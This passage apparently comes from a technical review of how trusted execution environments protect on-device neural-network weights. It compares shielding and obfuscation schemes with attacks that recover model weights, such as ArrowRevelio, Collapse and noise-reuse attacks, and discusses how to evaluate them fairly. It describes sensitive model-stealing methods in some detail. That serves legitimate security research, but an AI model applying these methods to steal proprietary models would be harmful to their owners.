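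These results don't show how much private information each layer holds. If the attacker can relearn a hidden layer from a few hundred labels, hiding it achieves little, even if its contents are private. The two main findings are also in some tension. Fine-tuning changed the filters so little that the attacker could match them to the public model, but the attacker who had only the public model did very badly. Small changes to many weights may matter a great deal, but the attack against full shielding may also have been poor, as other researchers' results with few queries suggest.

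### What the early papers got right

DarkneTZ, ShadowNet and SOTER all stated whom they were defending against. DarkneTZ (Mo et al.) assumed the attacker might be the device's owner, a malicious app or a compromised operating system, and trusted only the TEE. ShadowNet (Sun et al.) listed what the attacker could see and excluded side channels and tampering. SOTER (Shen et al.) said it did not try to hide what the model's answers reveal.

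SOTER also protects against tampering, which the re-test's theft scores do not measure. An attacker could change the exposed weights to make the model give wrong answers, which could be dangerous in a car that uses the model to detect obstacles. To detect this, the TEE mixes the user's inputs with test inputs whose correct results it already has. Shen and colleagues altered exposed weights at random 10,000 times. SOTER detected every change, and in 99.9% of cases it needed fewer than ten test inputs.

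The designers' claims about membership also held up better in the re-test than their claims about theft, although the re-test's membership scores have weaknesses too. Mo and colleagues found that shielding the last layers reduced their attack more than shielding the first, and in the re-test their system, DarkneTZ, had somewhat lower membership scores than Serdab. They described DarkneTZ as a first step.

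### The limits of the re-test

The re-test of the five schemes used only image classifiers with at most 100 classes as victims. Shen and colleagues had tested a text translation model and an image classifier for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The benchmark includes BART, a text model, but only with full shielding, no shielding and TEESlice. Its results for the five older schemes may well extend to text models, since those are also usually fine-tuned, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

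Every victim model in the benchmark began as a public model. In discussing threats to validity, Zhang and colleagues defend the attacker's use of public models and data as realistic, and for most companies it probably is. They do not discuss how much their results depend on the victims having started as public models. Because the benchmark includes no victim trained from scratch, that dependence has to be inferred from the design of each scheme.

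### A victim trained from scratch

Suppose a company trains ResNet18 from random weights on its own data. The attacker can still download a public ResNet18 and train it on the victim's answers, so the full-shielding score would probably change little. But the public weights would no longer resemble the hidden ones. The order of filters within a layer is arbitrary and depends on the random starting point, so even two networks that learn the same features usually store them in different places.

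DarkneTZ would gain almost nothing from this, because its attacker copies every layer except the last from the device and relearns the last from labels, without using the public model. The control in the SOTER paper gives similar evidence. The attacker there filled in unknown weights with random values, and his copy still improved sharply as AegisDNN exposed more layers.

Serdab would probably look much better, because the public model's first four layers would send their results to the fifth layer in the wrong order, and the attacker would have to train replacements for those four layers from a few hundred labels. The improvement might not be real, however. An attacker could also train the replacements on any results that the TEE sends to the GPU undisguised. The benchmark's attacker ignores those results, so its score would fall more than the actual risk.

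With Magnitude, the attacker would know where the missing weights belong and that each is larger in magnitude than the exposed weights it was chosen over, but not its exact size or sign. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so hiding 1% would leave the attacker roughly 110,000 numbers to estimate from a few hundred labels. With SOTER, the attacker would have nothing to replace the hidden layers with and no public layer from which to estimate the secret multipliers.

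ShadowNet would probably gain most, because the attacker could no longer identify its shuffled filters by their resemblance to public ones. The theorem by Sun and colleagues assumes that the attacker has no reason to prefer one set of original weights to another, which would be much closer to the truth. The exposed filters would still have the simple structure that the parameter count didn't reflect, so another attack might work.

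If this reasoning is right, the ranking of the schemes depends on how the company trained its model. ShadowNet, which had the highest reported relative accuracy in the re-test, could leak least, and DarkneTZ could leak most. Training a second set of victim models from random weights on the same four datasets would be enough to test this. The benchmark's existing attacks on four of the schemes would run on these models unchanged.

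## Testing schemes that obfuscate the exposed weights

A low attack score against a scheme that disguises its exposed weights can mean that the attacker could not undo the disguise or did not try. The benchmark's basic attack can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the attacker copies whatever the device exposes into his substitute model and starts training without trying to undo the disguise. ShadowNet scored badly in the re-test largely because Zhang and colleagues added a step that put its shuffled filters back in order.

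### Starting from scrambled weights

Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker skips such a step. They applied the weight transformations of five published schemes to BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 models. They tested the three text models on MNLI, SST-2 and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, for ten combinations of model and task. The full-shielding attacker averaged 62.5% accuracy. An attacker who started from the disguised weights averaged 39.6% to 41.1%, depending on the scheme.

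Random guessing would do as well, scoring about 1% on CIFAR-100, 33% on MNLI (which has three possible answers) and 50% on the other two tasks, for an average of 40.1% over the ten combinations. The relative accuracies of 0.63 to 0.66 therefore depend on the number of possible answers and contain no information about the schemes.

An attacker can discard exposed weights that make his substitute worse and start from the public model, which gives him the full-shielding score. A relative accuracy well below 1 therefore shows that the evaluator ran a worse attack than one already available, although a small shortfall can also come from chance variation between training runs.

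*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks earlier schemes with its own attack, then proposes a scheme, also called LoRO, that adds a mask to every weight. It reports a model-stealing score of 0.94 for LoRO, presumably relative to full shielding, and at least 3.37 for the earlier schemes. The LoRO score is hard to interpret, because an attacker would score about 0.94 either if the weights revealed nothing or if the attacker did not know how to use them.

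### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, looked for a property that the earlier disguises leave unchanged. Most of those schemes rescale the columns of a weight matrix, shuffle them, or do both. If a column is pictured as an arrow, rescaling changes its length and shuffling changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction. Fine-tuning changes the direction only slightly, so each disguised column still points almost the same way as the public column it came from.

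The cosine is the usual way to compare the directions of two columns. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling the column (3, 4) to get (6, 8) doesn't change its direction, so the cosine between the two is 1. ArrowMatch, Wang and colleagues' attack, pairs each disguised column with the public column closest to it in direction. It then adjusts the lengths and trains the substitute on labels for less than 1% of the training data.

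The tests of ArrowMatch covered four models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, with seven datasets and five obfuscation schemes. The attacker's relative accuracy averaged 1.67, compared with 1.70 for no shielding, which closes roughly 96% of the gap between full shielding and no shielding. The attack recovered the columns' positions and adjusted their lengths, each with more than 98% accuracy.

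ArrowCloak, the defence in the same paper, changes the directions as well. For each column wᵢ, the TEE exposes

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then shuffles the columns. Here pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers chosen for each column, and v is a secret arrow that all the columns share. If p = 2 and qv = (−8, 6), the column (3, 4) becomes (−2, 14), and its cosine with the original falls to 0.71. The TEE can correct the GPU's results cheaply, because it has to multiply the input by only one extra column.

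ArrowMatch did far worse against ArrowCloak. Wang and colleagues report 10% more leakage than under full shielding and 6.5 times less than under the best earlier scheme, though the substitute's accuracy did not fall 6.5-fold. The two figures are consistent if both count only the excess over full shielding, which would be about 0.10 for ArrowCloak and 0.65 for the best earlier scheme.

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowMatch to exploit weight directions that obfuscation leaves unchanged, and ArrowCloak to change those directions. Their test confirmed that ArrowCloak defeats ArrowMatch, but it did not show whether ArrowCloak would withstand an attacker who had read its description.

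### Breaking ArrowCloak without queries

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) describes such an attack. All the masks in a layer are multiples of the same vector v, so the exposed matrix contains one dominant direction. The attacker estimates that direction from the exposed matrix alone, removes it from both the exposed and the public columns, and can then match columns by direction again, because a column of 768 numbers loses only one dimension. In the three classifiers that Liu and colleagues examined, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction in every layer.

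The ArrowRevelio attack needs the exact public model and one disguised copy of the weights. It uses no queries, labels or training, and it took less than 12 seconds on BERT-Base.

| Model and task | Columns returned to their positions | Victim's score | Rebuilt model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
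| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, which shows how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one. Liu and colleagues also attacked two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, one adapted to jewellery and the other to emoji. They recovered every position in both, but the rebuilt generators' pictures differed noticeably from those of the original models. The pictures' structural similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.61 for jewellery and 0.85 for emoji.

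The classifier results probably depend on the attacker being able to read the final layer, which has no public counterpart. Liu and colleagues list 48 protected matrices for the image classifier, four for each of its 12 blocks, which suggests that the final layer was left undisguised. If a company kept that layer in the TEE, as DarkneTZ does, the attacker would have to learn it from the victim's labels. The theft would then require queries, though probably few.

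Wang and colleagues had also given a cryptographic argument for ArrowCloak's security. They rewrote the task of recovering the weights to resemble Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors is to solve, Wang and colleagues needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they wrote ArrowCloak as an instance of Learning with Errors, and that instance may be easy. Liu and colleagues also point out that the conversion to whole numbers introduces an unexplained scaling factor.

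Liu and colleagues also tested the argument's conditions on the data. Wang and colleagues had checked that the changes made by fine-tuning follow a bell curve and are large enough. Liu and colleagues built an artificial victim whose changes were drawn from a bell curve, and the attack still returned 99.9% of the columns to their positions. Meeting the bell-curve condition is therefore not enough to protect a model.

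### Breaking five schemes with several copies

A month later, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the whole family of lightweight obfuscation schemes. The attacker removes the masks by comparing several copies of the weights obfuscated under different keys, matches the result to the public model, and then trains it on a few labels. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting substitutes over the same ten combinations, where substitutes averaged 62.5% under full shielding and 91.1% with no shielding.

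| Scheme | Disguise, as Zhou and colleagues model it | Started from disguised weights | After Collapse | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Alters a few scattered weights | 39.6% | 90.5% | 98% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask with a simple repeating structure | 41.1% | 90.6% | 98% |
| TSQP | Rescales columns | 40.5% | 90.5% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles columns | 41.0% | 90.6% | 98% |
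| ArrowCloak | Rescales, masks and shuffles | 41.0% | 90.3% | 97% |
| All of these combined | All of the above | 39.7% | 90.0% | 96% |

All 60 substitutes scored within three percentage points of the no-shielding result for the same model and task. Relative accuracy was about 1.45 for both LoRO and ArrowCloak, whose designers had reported about 0.94 and 1.10 respectively. The three papers used different models and tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the attackers in the earlier tests were clearly too weak.

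Zhou and colleagues may have attacked a weaker version of TSQP than the published one. TSQP first trains a set of stand-in weights to be unlike the real ones and then rescales them. Zhou and colleagues tested only each scheme's transformation of the weight matrix, which they write for TSQP as plain rescaling. If they applied the rescaling to the real weights, they left out the protection that the stand-in weights add. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can easily remove or convert the extra operations in such schemes, which would make the difference unimportant, but testing the full TSQP design would settle the question.

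Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make the theft easier, because each change gives the attacker another copy to compare. They kept the scattered alterations fixed in their tests, and although they describe how to adapt the attack to a scheme that renews these alterations, they report no scores for that case.

### Noise that the TEE reuses

A TEE can also leak its secrets through the noise that it adds to the values passing to the GPU. In some designs, as in Slalom, it adds a random list of numbers m to an input and later subtracts the noise's effect, mW. Calculating mW for fresh noise is as much work as the multiplication it was meant to avoid. The cheap solution is to prepare a few noise lists n₁ to n_K in advance, store them with their effects, and mix them with new random coefficients each time:

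m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed why this is unsafe. Every m is different, but all are mixtures of the same K lists. Once an attacker has observed K independent mixtures, he can calculate what they have in common and cancel the noise from any later message. He does not need to know K in advance, because new observations stop adding information once he has K independent mixtures.

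Saini and colleagues found that, with K = 10, the attack always failed with fewer than ten observations and always succeeded with ten or more. Using a random subset of the stored lists for each message, or storing more lists, only increased the time or the number of observations the attack needed.

The attack recovers the secret shuffle of one layer at a time. On a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters, it needed 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each layer took about 101 minutes. The rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 words or word-pieces per second, compared with 18 for the shielded version.

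Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse, this attack does not need a public model, so training the victim from scratch would not stop it. The attacker must be able to choose the values that enter the TEE, not just record the traffic. Saini and colleagues also attacked their own simulation of a design like TransLinkGuard. They added stored noise to the simulation because they judged that no practical version could do without it. Fresh noise raised the wait for the first word of an answer from 3.6 seconds to 187. The result therefore applies to designs that reuse noise, and the published TransLinkGuard is vulnerable only if its operators reuse it too.

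Saini and colleagues found the same weakness in SOTER's defence against tampering, which TSQP also uses. SOTER's hidden test inputs are mixtures of ten stored ones. An attacker who has recorded enough traffic can recognise them, process them honestly and alter everything else. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated data drawn from a bell curve, so attacking a real network might take more recordings. But Shen and colleagues measured their 100% detection rate against an attacker who did not try to find the tests.

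### Measures of recovery

The attacker's final accuracy reflects both what he recovered from the disguised weights and what he learned from labels. The obfuscation papers add three measures that separate these two contributions.

The most direct measure is the share of secrets recovered. The evaluator knows the true shuffle, so he can count how many columns the attacker returned to their places. Random placement gets one column right on average, or 0.13% of a matrix with 768 columns. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the wrong public model, a GPT-2 that other developers had trained independently, he recovered 0.09% of the positions, which is close to chance. The rebuilt model's accuracy on SST-2 was 51.8%, about the same as guessing. The attacker can detect the mistake himself, because a wrong public model gives no clear matches.

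For Collapse, Zhou and colleagues checked every stage against the true secrets, using the combined disguise on BERT-Base and MNLI. On average over three runs, the attacker lined up 100% of the columns between copies, recovered the masks with 99.97% similarity, and restored the original order of 100% of the columns. The attacker also found the scattered altered weights with about 99% accuracy. These checks cover only one of the ten combinations, but they show that the final accuracy did not come from the labels alone.

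A high recovery rate does not guarantee a useful copy. Using BERT-Base and SST-2, Liu and colleagues tested stronger versions of ArrowCloak with r shared arrows instead of one.

| Number of shared arrows | Positions recovered | Agreement with the victim | Work left for the TEE, compared with full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
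| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 mask directions, the attacker still knew where almost every column belonged, but the copied model agreed with the victim no more often than a coin toss would. The attacker could no longer separate the masks from the part of each column that lay in the same 512 directions. An evaluator who measured only how well the attacker recovered column positions would have judged all five versions equally broken. At 512 directions, the TEE did about as much arithmetic as if it had run the protected layers itself.

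The second measure is the substitute's score before any training. ArrowRevelio's substitutes reached 94% to 99.5% agreement on the classifiers without any labels, so all of that agreement came from the exposed weights and the public model. The DistShield paper reports an attack that recovered over 97% of performance without queries or training. A high untrained score is strong evidence of a leak. It also doesn't depend on the query budget, so it is easier to compare between papers than a score after training on 1% of the data. However, a small error, such as a wrong scale in one layer, can ruin an untrained copy that a few hundred labels would repair, so a low untrained score is weak evidence of protection.

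The third measure is the number of observations the attacker used. ArrowRevelio needed one copy of the weights, Collapse needs at least four that it can align, and the attack on reused noise needed ten mixtures before it could begin to attack the shuffle. These numbers describe particular attacks and do not guarantee that a scheme is safe when the attacker has fewer observations. ArrowRevelio breaks ArrowCloak without any change of keys, although the Collapse results alone might suggest that ArrowCloak is safe if the TEE changes its keys no more than twice.

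### A new disguise and an old attack

After breaking the existing obfuscation schemes, Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger one. It mixes pairs of columns so that no exposed column is a copy of a single original, and does the same to the rows. When they ran Collapse against it with the same settings as before, the substitute's relative accuracy averaged 1.00, the same as under full shielding.

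| Model and task | Full shielding | New disguise | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 53.4% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.8% | 35.9% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.2% | 60.0% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.4% | 67.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.1% | 70.8% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.2% | 66.9% | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.4% | 74.7% | 1.03 |
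| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.6% | 67.5% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.5% | 64.0% | 0.92 |

Some results are far from the average of 1.00, in both directions. Zhou and colleagues describe the 0.78 for ViT-Base as even better protection, but an attacker would discard the disguised weights and get the 68.4% accuracy available without them. If he keeps the better result in each row, his relative accuracy averages 1.06. The 1.31 may come from a failed full-shielding run, because that run's 51.2% accuracy is hardly better than guessing on a task with two answers. The table omits BERT-Base on QNLI, which the tests of the older schemes included.

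Zhou and colleagues state that they ran only the existing Collapse attack, without adapting it to the new disguise, and that they claim no general security for the disguise. They leave attacks on the new mixing step to future work. Collapse relies on each exposed column being a copy of a single original column, and the new disguise removes that property. Collapse's failure was therefore predictable, as was ArrowMatch's failure against ArrowCloak.

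A rough count suggests that a better attack could exist. A layer of BERT-Base exposes a 768 × 768 matrix, or about 590,000 numbers. In the version of the disguise that Zhou and colleagues spell out, the two mixing steps depend on about 1,500 secret numbers. A mask of the size in their worked example adds about 3,000, and there are also a few shuffles and scattered alterations. The attacker knows the weights approximately from the public model, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The attacker would still need a method for solving them, and the small changes from fine-tuning might obscure the solution. But with so few secrets, the 1.00 is not evidence that the exposed weights contain nothing useful.

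The same caution applies to any obfuscation scheme that scores as well as full shielding. ShadowNet, LoRO and ArrowCloak all did nearly as well as full shielding in their designers' tests, but other researchers later recovered most of the model in each case.

An evaluator can make such a score more informative by giving the attacker some of the secrets. For the new disguise, he could reveal the row mixing and run the attack again, then reveal the column mixing instead. If revealing either one raised the substitute's accuracy to about 90%, the protection would depend entirely on how hard the other was to guess, and researchers would know which step to attack next. If neither did, he would need to check that the attack worked with both revealed, because the low score might come from a fault in the attack.

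## What later work asks of an evaluation

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues set the first common standard for testing partial shielding. It requires an attacker with a public model, several measures of leakage, both reference points, and scores close to those of full shielding. Later researchers have kept these requirements and added others, partly because the benchmark doesn't specify how to run an attack well or when to count it as a success.

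### Practices for running the attack

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk and colleagues use their review of 47 papers to make 11 recommendations for work before, during and beyond the experiments.

| Stage | Topic | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Threat model | State the attacker's data, his knowledge of the victim's architecture, any pretrained models and the data behind them, the outputs he sees and his query budget |
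| Before | Experimental set-up | Use datasets and victims of varying difficulty, including those in earlier work; check the attacker's data for overlap with the victim's; choose a substitute that fits what the attacker knows |
| During | Baselines | Compare the attack with leading attacks that have an identical threat model |
| During | Effectiveness | Report both accuracy and fidelity, give the victim's accuracy, and leave a predefined test set unchanged |
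| During | Efficiency | Report the number of queries in relation to the complexity of the victim or its task |
| During | Ablation | Test what each new part of the attack contributes |
| Beyond | Real services | Try the attack on deployed systems, but keep a stable set-up for comparison |
| Beyond | Defences | Test the attack against leading defences designed for the same threat model |
| Beyond | Negative results | Publish them, especially results on defences |
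| Beyond | Reproducibility | Publish documented code and a detailed account of the experiments |
| Beyond | Ethics | Follow good disclosure practice when a model is particularly easy to steal |

Oliynyk and colleagues treat the transfer rate separately because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. In twelve of the papers they reviewed, the maximum change allowed to each pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and a larger change generally makes transfer easier. The size of the change may therefore affect the score more than the method of stealing does. Six of the twelve papers use the benchmark's limit of 0.03, so the benchmark's transfer rates are not comparable with those in the other six.

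The review covers attackers who see only a model's outputs, so an evaluator of partial shielding has to add the readable weights to the threat model. Ablation, removing one part of a system to see what it contributed, carries over especially well. Running the attack without the exposed weights gives the full-shielding score. Running it without the step that undoes a disguise shows how much that step achieves. Zhou and colleagues tested this by also training substitutes directly from the disguised weights, and those substitutes scored no better than guessing. Running the attack without the public model would show how much a result depends on the victim's origin, which the benchmark did not measure for the older schemes.

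Two omissions from the 11 recommendations matter more for partial shielding than for output-only theft. None of them calls for repeated training runs or error bars, although three nearly identical attacks on ResNet18 in the benchmark gave scores 6 to 11 points apart. The recommendations also lack guidance for people who design defences, which is what designers of shielding schemes need most. The recommendation on defences is addressed to people who design attacks, and Oliynyk and colleagues say only that the field should develop guidelines for defences like those for adversarial examples, where researchers routinely test a defence against adaptive attacks.

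### Splitting the network before training it

No number of failed attacks can prove that privately trained weights reveal nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own design, TEESlice, by exposing only weights that never saw the private data. They adapted the training method from an earlier system, NetTailor, and it works as follows:

1. The company downloads a public network and leaves its weights as they are. This is the backbone.
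2. It adds many small private slices. Each takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a later one, and is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.
3. It trains the slices on private data, along with a number for each slice that scales its output. A slice with a number near zero has little influence.
4. It deletes the slices with the smallest numbers in rounds, retraining as it goes. It deletes more only while the accuracy stays above 99% of the original victim's.
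5. It ships the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers inside the TEE, and the backbone's linear layers on the GPU.

The GPU still has to process values that depend on the private slices, so the TEE masks them. It rounds each value to a whole number, adds a random mask and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime p. Suppose p is 257, the layer doubles its input, the true value is 100 and the mask is 200. The TEE sends 43, the remainder of 300, and the GPU returns 86. The mask alone would give 400, so the TEE subtracts 400 and takes the remainder again, which gives 200, the right answer. If every mask from 0 to 256 is equally likely, every input has the same chance of producing 43.

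An attacker who controls the device therefore sees backbone weights he could have downloaded, masked values he could have generated at random, and the model's answers. Only the answers depend on the private training, and he would see those under full shielding too. Cryptographers use a similar argument when they show that an attacker could have produced everything he observes by himself.

The argument covers every attack on the exposed weights, including those not yet invented, whatever the query budget, dataset or attacker's skill. Attack scores for TEESlice therefore serve mainly to check that the implementation matches the design, whereas they were the main evidence of protection for the five older schemes.

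Splitting first can reduce accuracy, because the company can't adjust most of the network to its task. eNNclave, an earlier scheme, kept a public backbone and put only the last layer in the TEE. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it lost 34% of accuracy on average. TEESlice's small slices avoid most of that loss, though some of the published models still lose several points.

### What still leaks

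Zhang and colleagues do not try to stop leakage through the model's answers. An attacker can still train a substitute on the labels or guess that a record was in the training data because the model classifies it correctly. An evaluator has to measure both attacks, since the argument about the exposed weights does not cover them.

An attacker who reads the backbone also learns which public model to download as a starting point, and can use that model to prepare adversarial examples. The pattern of slices that survive pruning may reveal a little more, because the private data helped to determine it. The benchmark assumes that the attacker knows this pattern, so its theft scores already account for it. The argument fails altogether if the company fine-tunes the backbone on private data before adding the slices, which it might do to gain a few points of accuracy.

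The masks are the weakest point in practice. *TEESlice*, the expanded paper, notes that the encryption is unbreakable only if the TEE never reuses a mask, and that preparing the correction for each mask takes about as much computation as running the layer. Zhang and colleagues answer that the TEE can prepare the corrections in advance, or the company can compute them on its own servers, so neither method slows the model during use.

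That answer is right about the waiting time, but it leaves out the total amount of work. If the TEE prepares the corrections, it does about as much arithmetic on the backbone's linear layers as it would under full shielding, only earlier. This suits an app that someone opens a few times a day, but not a camera that runs all the time, because the TEE has no idle hours. If the company prepares the corrections, it has to send new ones for every use. A layer with 64 output channels of 56 × 56 positions needs 200,704 corrections per picture, or about 0.8 MB at four bytes each. A camera that analysed ten pictures a second would have to receive about 8 MB a second for that layer alone.

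The work of preparing masks gives developers a reason to reuse them. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can cancel reused masks. The 3.8% share of arithmetic that Zhang and colleagues report for TEESlice, with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, can't include this preparation. An evaluation of such a design should state who prepares the masks, whether any mask repeats and how much work the preparation takes.

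An attacker who controls the GPU can also return false results. *TEESlice* describes an attack in which he changes the values slightly and watches how the TEE's output responds to work out what is inside. Some designs try to catch this by sending the GPU the same input twice and comparing the results, but an attacker who recognises the repeat can make the same change both times. Masking each copy differently prevents this by making the two inputs look different. TEESlice instead uses a quick mathematical check, which the TEE can run periodically. Tampering between checks may go undetected, so the protection depends on the interval, and an evaluator needs to report it.

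### A theft defined as a game

Schemes that expose disguised private weights can't use the argument from splitting first, so tests remain the main evidence for them. Zhou and colleagues try to make such tests comparable with the win-or-lose game mentioned earlier, which fixes the rules before anyone runs an attack. It takes place in four steps:

1. The owner fine-tunes a public model into the victim and installs it under the scheme, which changes its keys on a fixed schedule.
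2. The attacker receives the public model, the architecture and a full description of the scheme. He may use up to B labelled examples and observe up to T versions of the disguised weights. He also sees the traffic between the TEE and the GPU.
3. He runs any attack that finishes in a feasible time and may choose later queries in the light of earlier ones. He then hands over a substitute.
4. The evaluator scores the substitute and the victim on the same test set. The attacker wins if the substitute is at most δ less accurate than the victim.

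For example, an evaluation of ViT-Base, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100 could set T to 4, the smallest number of versions with which the Collapse attack can work. It could set B to 500, or 1% of the training images, and δ to five percentage points. The unshielded model scores 90.44%, so the attacker would need 85.44%.

| Attacker's position | Substitute accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full shielding, labels only | 68.44% | Loses |
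| Collapse against ArrowCloak | 89.82% | Wins |
| Collapse against the new disguise that Zhou and colleagues propose | 53.40% | Loses |

The first row shows that 500 labels are not enough to win without the exposed weights, so ArrowCloak's weights must have made the difference. The 90.44% is not quite the number the definition calls for, because Zhou and colleagues trained the victim further on the attacker's labels before scoring it. The victim's accuracy as shipped may differ slightly, but the attacker's margin is more than four points.

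When T is 1 and B is 0, collapse can't start, so an evaluator who knew no other attack would record a loss for the attacker. But ArrowRevelio, the attack by Liu and colleagues, needs only one copy of the weights and no labels. It rebuilt a similar image classifier protected by ArrowCloak to 90.78% accuracy, against 92.37% for the victim. The attacker therefore wins, at least if he can read the final layer. A result in the game thus depends on the best attack anyone has tried. Extra observations never hurt an attacker, because he can ignore those he doesn't need, so researchers could rank schemes by the smallest T and B at which anyone has won. For ArrowCloak on this task, this would be one copy and no labels.

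The game resembles a cryptographic security definition, but a security proof would also have to show that every feasible attack wins with at most negligible probability. Cryptographers usually do this by showing that a winning attacker could also solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard. Zhou and colleagues state that their criterion defines a successful attack and does not claim that any scheme prevents one. They also define success by a single comparison of accuracies rather than by a probability, so if the substitute's accuracy is close to the threshold, the same attack may win with one random starting point and lose with another.

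They do prove the weaker claim that combining two disguises need not make theft easier. The proof assumes that an attacker who faces one of the disguises alone could simulate everything he would see under both. Anyone who could break the combination could then break that disguise by running the simulation first. This result compares schemes without establishing an absolute level of protection, so if both disguises are easy to break, the combination may be too.

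Another of their theorems helps evaluators more directly. Any sequence of the four common disguises, which are scattered changes S, a simply structured mask L, rescaled columns D and shuffled columns Π, reduces to one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π

Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and a shuffle followed by a rescaling can be rewritten as a rescaling followed by a shuffle. Adding more layers of the same operations therefore doesn't produce a new kind of scheme. An evaluator can attack the general formula once before turning to individual schemes, and Collapse succeeds against that formula. The theorem doesn't cover schemes that use other operations. GroupCover mixes groups of similar weight vectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a public model might help an attacker guess those groups, but they did not test this.

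### Tests of five schemes against the standard

The table applies the main requirements to the tests that accompanied five schemes.

| Scheme | Public model for the attacker | Attack adapted to the scheme | Main measure | Query budget | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (2020) | No | Classifier trained on the exposed layers' outputs | Membership precision | No theft test | No shielding and random guessing |
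| SOTER (2022) | No | No attempt to remove the secret multiplier | Substitute accuracy | 10% of the training examples | An earlier scheme with only public weights exposed, and one with undisguised layers |
| TEESlice (2023) | Yes | Three guesses at the architecture | Accuracy, with six further measures | Under 1% of the training data, then 12 budgets up to 30,000 | Full shielding and no shielding |
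| ArrowCloak (2025) | Yes | No, only an attack on earlier disguises | Substitute accuracy | Under 1% of the training data | Full shielding and no shielding |
| New disguise by Zhou and colleagues (2026) | Yes | No, as they state themselves | Substitute accuracy | Typically under 1% of the training data | Full shielding and no shielding |

After 2023 it became normal for evaluations to use public models and both reference points, but not adaptive attacks. The two most recent disguises were tested with attacks built for older ones. TensorShield, a 2025 design, also depends on the strength of the attack used. It stops disguising data once a membership attack scores close to what it scores against full shielding, so a weak attack would make it stop too soon.

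Uncertainty is the least developed part of these evaluations. Zhang and colleagues report p-values for TEESlice, but p-values can't establish that two scores are equal. Zhou and colleagues state that the main results for Collapse come from a single random seed. Nearly all of their accuracies on text tasks match a whole number of correct answers out of 512 or 1,024, so they probably scored each model on a sample of that size. With 512 examples, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.6 points, so a substitute whose true accuracy is six points below the victim's could easily pass a test that allows a five-point gap.

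Most of the scores for their new disguise don't fit those totals and may come from a different sample or from averages. Four of the nine differences from full shielding are under 2.5 points, too small to interpret at this sample size. Two others are about 15 points in opposite directions, much more than sampling error could explain. Differences between training runs are a likelier cause, and repeating the runs would measure them.

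### The cost of meeting the standard

Following all of this advice would take a great deal of computing. If an evaluator ran 15 pairs of attacks on each of the benchmark's 20 combinations of network and dataset, with the noise seen in the ResNet18 runs, the 90% confidence interval for each average difference would extend about three points in either direction. This would require training 600 substitutes for one scheme at one query budget, and 7,200 for all 12 budgets. Most of the older schemes also have a setting for how much to shield, and testing several settings would multiply the work again.

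An evaluator can save work by starting with attacks that need little or no training, such as ArrowRevelio, because one successful attack is enough to reject a scheme. Only a scheme that survives these attacks needs hundreds of runs to show that it is close to full shielding. Inventing an attack for a new disguise is harder to plan for, because it takes expert time and may fail. Designers could make such attacks easier to develop by publishing their code and the secrets from a few test installations, so that others could check each step of an attack.

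### The bias towards image classifiers

Nearly all of this advice comes from experiments on small images. Of the 47 papers in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST, and only eight used CIFAR-100. None attacked a vision transformer such as ViT-Base. Success on an easy dataset may not carry over to a harder one. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an attack that queried the victim with random noise and copied handwritten-digit classifiers, but failed on CIFAR-10.

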